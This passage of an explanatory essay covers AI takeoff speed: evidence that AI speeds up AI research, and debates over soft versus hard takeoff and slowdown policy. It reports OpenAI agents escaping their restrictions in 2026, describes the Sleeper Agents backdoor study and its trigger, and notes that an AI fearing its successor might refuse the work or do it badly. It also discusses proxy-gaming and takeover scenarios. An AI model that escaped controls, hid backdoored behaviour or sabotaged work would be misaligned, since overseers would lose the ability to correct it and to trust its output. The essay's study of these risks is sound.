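|---|---|---|
| Make a program that trains AI run faster | About 52 times faster | About 4 times faster |
| Solve an open-ended problem in AI safety | Closed 97% of the performance gap | Closed 23% in about a week |
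| Build AI models for 21 tasks, with $10 for each (FrontierML) | Gained 45.4 points | Gained 56 points |
| The same, with $200 for each | Gained 58.8 points | Gained 66.1 points |
| Choose and interpret experiments (TasteVal) | 2.3 times the human baseline | 1 |

In the safety experiment, people chose the problem and wrote the rules for scoring it. Choosing what to work on is a large part of research, and Anthropic says its models are still much weaker at it.

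FrontierML tests whether an AI can spend money usefully. Each agent gets a task, a few examples and a budget, and has to buy computing power and data, train a model and submit it. Opus 5.5 did slightly better with $200 than the human researcher did with $10. The agents were building small models for set tasks, such as generating screenshots, and none built a better version of itself, though Clark describes what they did as AI systems paying to make themselves better.

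TasteVal is the most relevant to the takeoff debate, because Davidson had argued that AI could ease the computing bottleneck by choosing more informative experiments. The company P-Zero Research tested this ability on eight tasks typical of AI development and compared AI models with 24 experts, some of whom had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The best model's choices were worth about 2.3 times as much computing power as the experts', at about a thirtieth of the cost. P-Zero Research estimated that this ability had doubled every three months since December 2025, much faster than in earlier years.

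The true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4, and the doubling time from 1.7 to 5 months. The experiments were also small enough to fit into a test, whereas the bottleneck at an AI company comes from the largest and most expensive experiments. Even so, this is some of the best evidence so far that AI could ease that bottleneck as well as write code.

A single researcher at the start-up Mirendil recently trained a fairly good language model in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of computing power. Clark thinks that a year earlier this would have taken a team of ten or more. Mirendil sells this kind of efficiency, so it had an incentive to present the project favorably. The researcher could also use many published methods, which make catching up with the leading models much easier than surpassing them.

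### Does the speed-up compound without human help?

AI can speed up AI research without starting an explosion, just as computers have long helped people design better computers. For an explosion, AI has to do nearly all the research, and each improvement has to make the next one come sooner.

The companies don't claim to have AI that designs its own successor. Anthropic wrote, "We are not there yet", and added that this wasn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Mirendil said much the same after training its model. In May 2026, *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gave at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In October, after seeing the results from TasteVal, Clark wrote that this now seemed more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028.

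Clark told the IMF that the singularity was here, though he still expected full recursive self-improvement to come later. The two claims are consistent because by "singularity" he meant an acceleration of science that people and AI bring about together. This is weaker than what Good described, and listeners who knew the word from Good or Yudkowsky could easily have misunderstood him.

The decisive stage is also still ahead by Bostrom's standard. His "crossover" comes when AI does most of the work of improving itself, and Anthropic's figure is about a quarter. One of Davidson's two measures starts earlier, when AI can readily automate 20 per cent of AI research tasks. If leading research under supervision counts as automating it, Anthropic passed that point in the summer of 2026. Someone who uses Davidson's model could therefore say that a takeoff has started and still expect it to take years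 to finish.

The timing of past progress gives little sign of a strong feedback loop. Epoch's index began rising faster in 2024, when AI wrote very little of the code at AI companies. Between early 2025 and the summer of 2026, AI's share of Anthropic's code grew from a few per cent to more than half, but the index kept rising at about the same rate. If AI had doubled the pace of progress across the industry, the index should have risen by about 28 points a year instead of 16.

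AI could be contributing substantially even if progress is steady. Ideas in AI may be getting harder to find, as they did in chip design, and the index might have slowed down without AI's help. But a contribution that only makes up for harder problems doesn't produce an explosion. In the feedback models, it corresponds to returns of about 1 or less, where each doubling of capability takes at least as long as the last.

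AI companies have also hired more researchers and bought far more chips every year, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress comes from AI. The cleanest test would be for a company to stop hiring and buying chips and see whether its models kept improving at least as fast. No leading company is likely to try this while it has competitors.

In his essay *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as essentially flat, even though its models kept improving on standard tests. Flat results are what he would expect if, as he argued in 2014, harder research problems cancel out gains in intelligence. Real tasks are better evidence than test questions because they include the vague goals and awkward details that tests leave out. But success rates on a company's hardest tasks can also stay low for some time and then rise quickly, as the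 strict score on ProgramBench did.

In September 2026 more than twenty researchers published a paper on how fast AI might advance. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Clark. According to the paper, some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. Such projects are much closer to the work of building a successor AI than the tasks METR can now measure, which take an expert a day or two.

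## Which path is thought safer, and what follows for policy?

Most writers who compare the two paths think a soft takeoff would be safer than a hard one, because people would have time to notice and correct mistakes. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* lists Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil among them. But a soft takeoff can also end badly. People who prefer one disagree about whether to stop AI development, slow it down, or carry on and learn from experience.

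### Why gradual change looks safer

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing". He imagined one that took perhaps less than 100 hours and came with no more warning than an earthquake, so nobody could plan a response. It might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment. With a soft takeoff, people might never agree on exactly when it began. Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, recalls Vinge telling him in 2008 that people could do a lot to shape the outcome if the transition took years.

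Vinge thought banning research was futile, so he looked for ways to help people keep up. He favoured intelligence amplification, which thousands of researchers were already working on. It might not slow the transition, but it could let people understand events and keep some control over them. His friend Mike Gannis objected that millions of years of violent evolution had shaped human brains, so machines designed from scratch might be safer than enhanced people. Vinge accepted the point and suggested doing the research in public so that many people would benefit. The closest thing to his plan today is researchers using AI to check other AI, which works only if they can trust the checker.

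Astral Codex Ten describes the practical advantages of a slow takeoff. People would see that something enormous was happening before the situation became desperate. Developers could test AIs slightly below human level and involve governments, and they wouldn't have to get everything right in advance.

J. Storrs Hall, an American computer scientist, thought a gradual change was also the most likely one. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book, he expected a full decade between the first general AIs that could improve themselves and AIs significantly more capable than people. He didn't think any person or group would control events in that decade, but he thought people could influence the AIs' characters. AIs could be considerate from the start, unlike young children, who are selfish at first and learn to be considerate. He recommended giving AIs traits they would want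 to keep as they improved themselves, such as the ability to prove they can be trusted.

Hall also expected AIs to keep trading with people. In his example, a skilled worker can make eight widgets or four of a more complicated product in an hour, while her neighbour can make only one of either. Both save time if they specialise and trade, even though the skilled worker is faster at making both products. But the example doesn't show that people would earn enough to live on, or that a much stronger AI would pay for resources it could take.

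The case for his forecast of a decade has weakened since then. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, and thought self-improvement would need a community of AIs as capable as research scientists. But AI has learned to program well before it has replaced many truck drivers. And once a company has one AI that can do a scientist's work, it can create a community by running copies of that AI.

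Hall also calculated that ten years after human-level AI arrived, the same program would run 1,000 times as fast on hardware of the same price. It could then produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Even in his gradual scenario, people would have far less time to respond at the end of the decade than at the beginning.

### How a slow takeoff could still go wrong

Christiano expects a slow takeoff but doesn't think that makes it safe. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes people gradually handing decisions to AIs that are good at improving whatever is easy to measure. For example, a police force's AI might reduce reported crime without preventing much crime. Each step seems sensible at the time, and the figures keep improving. By the time people realise the figures no longer reflect what they care about, they may no longer understand the systems well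 enough to take back control.

A longer takeoff also leaves more time for competition to make companies less cautious. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote in 2023, cited a cap on investors' returns as a safeguard against the incentive to take catastrophic risks for profit. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic, to avoid slowing down, had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. But those years gave the European Union time to pass its AI Act, so extra time can strengthen public safeguards even as companies weaken their own.

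A gradual takeoff could still leave one company or country in charge. Kokotajlo (2019) argued this by analogy with history in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a three-year lead would be equivalent to a thirty-year lead at today's pace. An army from 1945 would have easily defeated one from 1915, even though military technology improved gradually over those thirty years.

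### When would a hard takeoff be better?

Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that a hard takeoff would be preferable if the AI's designers had given it the right goals. Takeoff speed here means how fast the AI's intelligence rises, not how fast the world changes. A well-designed superintelligence would act with more knowledge and skill than a well-designed AI only slightly better than people, so the sooner the AI became superintelligent, the less damage its clumsier versions would do.

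The argument is valid, but it assumes that the hardest problem has already been solved. Sarma acknowledges that a soft takeoff might let people step in if the first systems had serious flaws.

A simple calculation shows how confident the designers would need to be. Suppose a flawed AI in a hard takeoff costs 100 units of harm, and a correct one costs nothing. A soft takeoff always causes 10 units of disruption, but gives people an even chance of fixing a flawed AI in time. If p is the probability that the design is correct, the expected harm is:

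hard takeoff: 100(1 − p)

soft takeoff: 10 + 50(1 − p)

The hard takeoff is better only if p is above 80 per cent. If the disruption does 1 unit of harm instead of 10, p has to be above 98 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the worse the final disaster is compared with the disruption along the way, the more certain the designers have to be. Few people who work on AI safety claim to be anywhere near that certain.

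### Altman's case for starting early

In 2023 Altman argued that building AGI sooner could make the takeoff slower. The LessWrong post *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* quotes his remark that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He expected an early start to reduce the hardware overhang and help developers coordinate. A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

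Suppose the number of AI chips in the world doubles every year. A ten-year delay in working out how to build human-level AI would then let its developers run about a thousand times as many copies on the first day. If they worked it out earlier, they would have to wait for more chips to run that many.

But an early start also gives safety researchers fewer years to prepare, and Altman's argument assumes that developers don't speed up the supply of chips. In early 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* points out that making more chips works against his case for starting early. The new chips could create an overhang even while in use, because their owners could switch them from existing AI models to a much better one.

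OpenAI planned to release increasingly powerful systems, learn from how people used them, and become more cautious as it approached AGI. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this to an oil company that accepts that climate change is dangerous, keeps pumping oil, and promises to respond very well later. He worries that such a company would wait for conclusive proof of a crisis and never get it.

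In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and in September it paused most work on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Alexander's fear that no evidence would ever be enough was therefore too pessimistic. But both pauses came after OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions, and waiting for such failures is risky if the next model is much more capable. Altman himself wrote in his essay that he expected the final stages of the transition to happen "pretty quickly" even if it started slowly.

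### Solve the problem first, or learn from weaker systems?

Yudkowsky wants people to solve the alignment problem before anyone builds superintelligence, and to stop development until they have. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. His main reason is that people will get only one chance with the first AI able to kill everyone, because if it does, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

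Christiano agrees that there will be a first dangerous attempt. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment before then through ordinary trial and error with weaker systems.

They disagree about how well those lessons will carry over. A weak AI may behave well because it shares people's goals or because it can't get away with anything else, and the two look the same in many tests. To study this problem, Evan Hubinger and colleagues created it on purpose in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. This result supports Christiano's claim that weak systems can reveal problems early, but it is also an example of a problem that Yudkowsky worries about.

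#### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel rejected Yudkowsky's position in a 2010 essay that appeared on the website of IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology. He was responding to the Singularity Institute, the organisation that later became MIRI. What he called its "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably wipe out the human race. He couldn't find a clear argument for this anywhere, so he reconstructed one from four premises:

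1. A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into something hostile.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it.
4. A hard takeoff will probably end badly unless the AI has a provably safe design.

Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible but doubted the other three. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they had already changed a great deal. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress up to that level to be gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. Such a proof would depend on current physics, which might be wrong, and on a precise definition of "safe",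 which nobody had.

He recommended building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. People could then decide together whether to continue, pause or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. But he insisted that humanity would never voluntarily halt technological progress. If he was right, people might be unable to pause when they needed to.

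Goertzel's strongest point was that during a delay people would die of diseases that advanced AI could help to cure. About 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75 per cent of the population. Even if AGI could prevent all those deaths from its first day, a year's delay would save lives on balance, counting only people now alive, if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Goertzel thought the risk was speculative, so he could reasonably doubt that a delay would reduce it by that much. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger would accept a delay of decades.

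They also differ over who should develop advanced AI. In *Superintelligence*, an essay named after Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) read Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation and perhaps limiting development to a small group of government-approved researchers. Goertzel preferred open development. Openness lets more people find flaws, but it also helps malicious users of early AGI, who worried Goertzel more than a hard takeoff did.

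### Does Yudkowsky's argument still need a sudden takeoff?

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) mainly argues that a powerful enough AI will probably have goals incompatible with human survival, because developers train AIs without being able to choose exactly what goals result. This argument doesn't require an AI to become superintelligent overnight. The AI in the book's story even puts off making itself much smarter, because it can't yet be sure that a smarter version would keep its goals.

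The book's argument does depend on a sharp line between "before", when an AI can't defeat humanity, and "after", when it can. An AI could approach that line slowly and still cross it only once. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the crossing to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach once it has left.

Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected in her review *More Was Possible* (2025) that the argument is much less convincing if AI improves gradually. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that work on one will probably work on the next. The book's answer is that a method can work on every AI too weak to win and still fail on the first one strong enough to. With that answer, the argument doesn't need a sudden takeoff, but a gradual one would still make its conclusion less certain, because people would have more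 chances to test their methods on AIs that are almost strong enough to win.

Salib (2026) also argues, in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, that any AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear a more capable successor, much as people do. But he draws a different lesson for policy, that regulators should pay more attention to the other risks of AI because self-improvement is less likely than most models assume. He may overstate how much depends on what AIs want. Today's systems help to build their successors because researchers ask them to, so an AI that feared the result would have to refuse or do the work badly to prevent it.

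### Preparing for many problems at once

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject the view that everything depends on alignment. They think AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Even if every AI did what its owners wanted, people would still have to deal with new weapons, the rights of digital minds, claims to resources in space, and the danger that whoever controls superintelligence will seize power.

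To show what this might be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Speeding up technology tenfold while people think at the same pace is like leaving technology at its usual pace but letting everyone stay awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

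An aligned superintelligence could help with many of these problems, but some will arrive before it does, and some solutions will be possible only while power is still widely spread. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend starting now. They propose spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools that help people make collective decisions, and removing rules that would needlessly stop governments from using advanced AI. They also suggest an early start on drafting laws about digital minds and property in space.

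Most of these measures would help in either kind of takeoff. Their main weakness is that people have to design institutions for technologies that don't exist yet. The tenfold speed-up is also uncertain, since MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower in fields that need long experiments, such as drug development.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, having them coordinate the pace of progress, and seeking cooperation between countries. A letter published that year, *Pacing the Frontier*, also called for control over the pace of AI. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed with Amodei and Musk posted "Dario is right".

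Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators can report a danger, but that alone doesn't slow anyone down. The other two proposals are harder because a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind, so each might refuse to go first even if all of them would prefer a slower race.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's delay of one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A company can therefore hold back a product it considers unsafe, but the example doesn't show whether it would do so if waiting meant losing to a competitor. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. A few days later, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, non-binding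 agreement on internal controls and outside auditors.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that limiting powerful AI to a few organisations would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks. This approach makes sense if AI spreads as slowly as they expect, but in a hard takeoff there would be little time to repair those defences.

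A badly designed slowdown could also make the eventual takeoff more sudden. If governments stopped large training runs for two years while the number of chips doubled every year, developers would have four times as many chips when they resumed. OpenAI suggested in a 2023 essay that the most advanced projects might one day agree to limit how fast the computing power for new models grows. This would avoid a sudden restart, but chips could still build up for other uses. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further and want international monitoring of any group of more than about eight of the best chips of 2024. Both proposals depend on dangerous AI needing hardware that inspectors can find. If Yudkowsky's 2008 guess about desktop computers proved right, neither would work for long.
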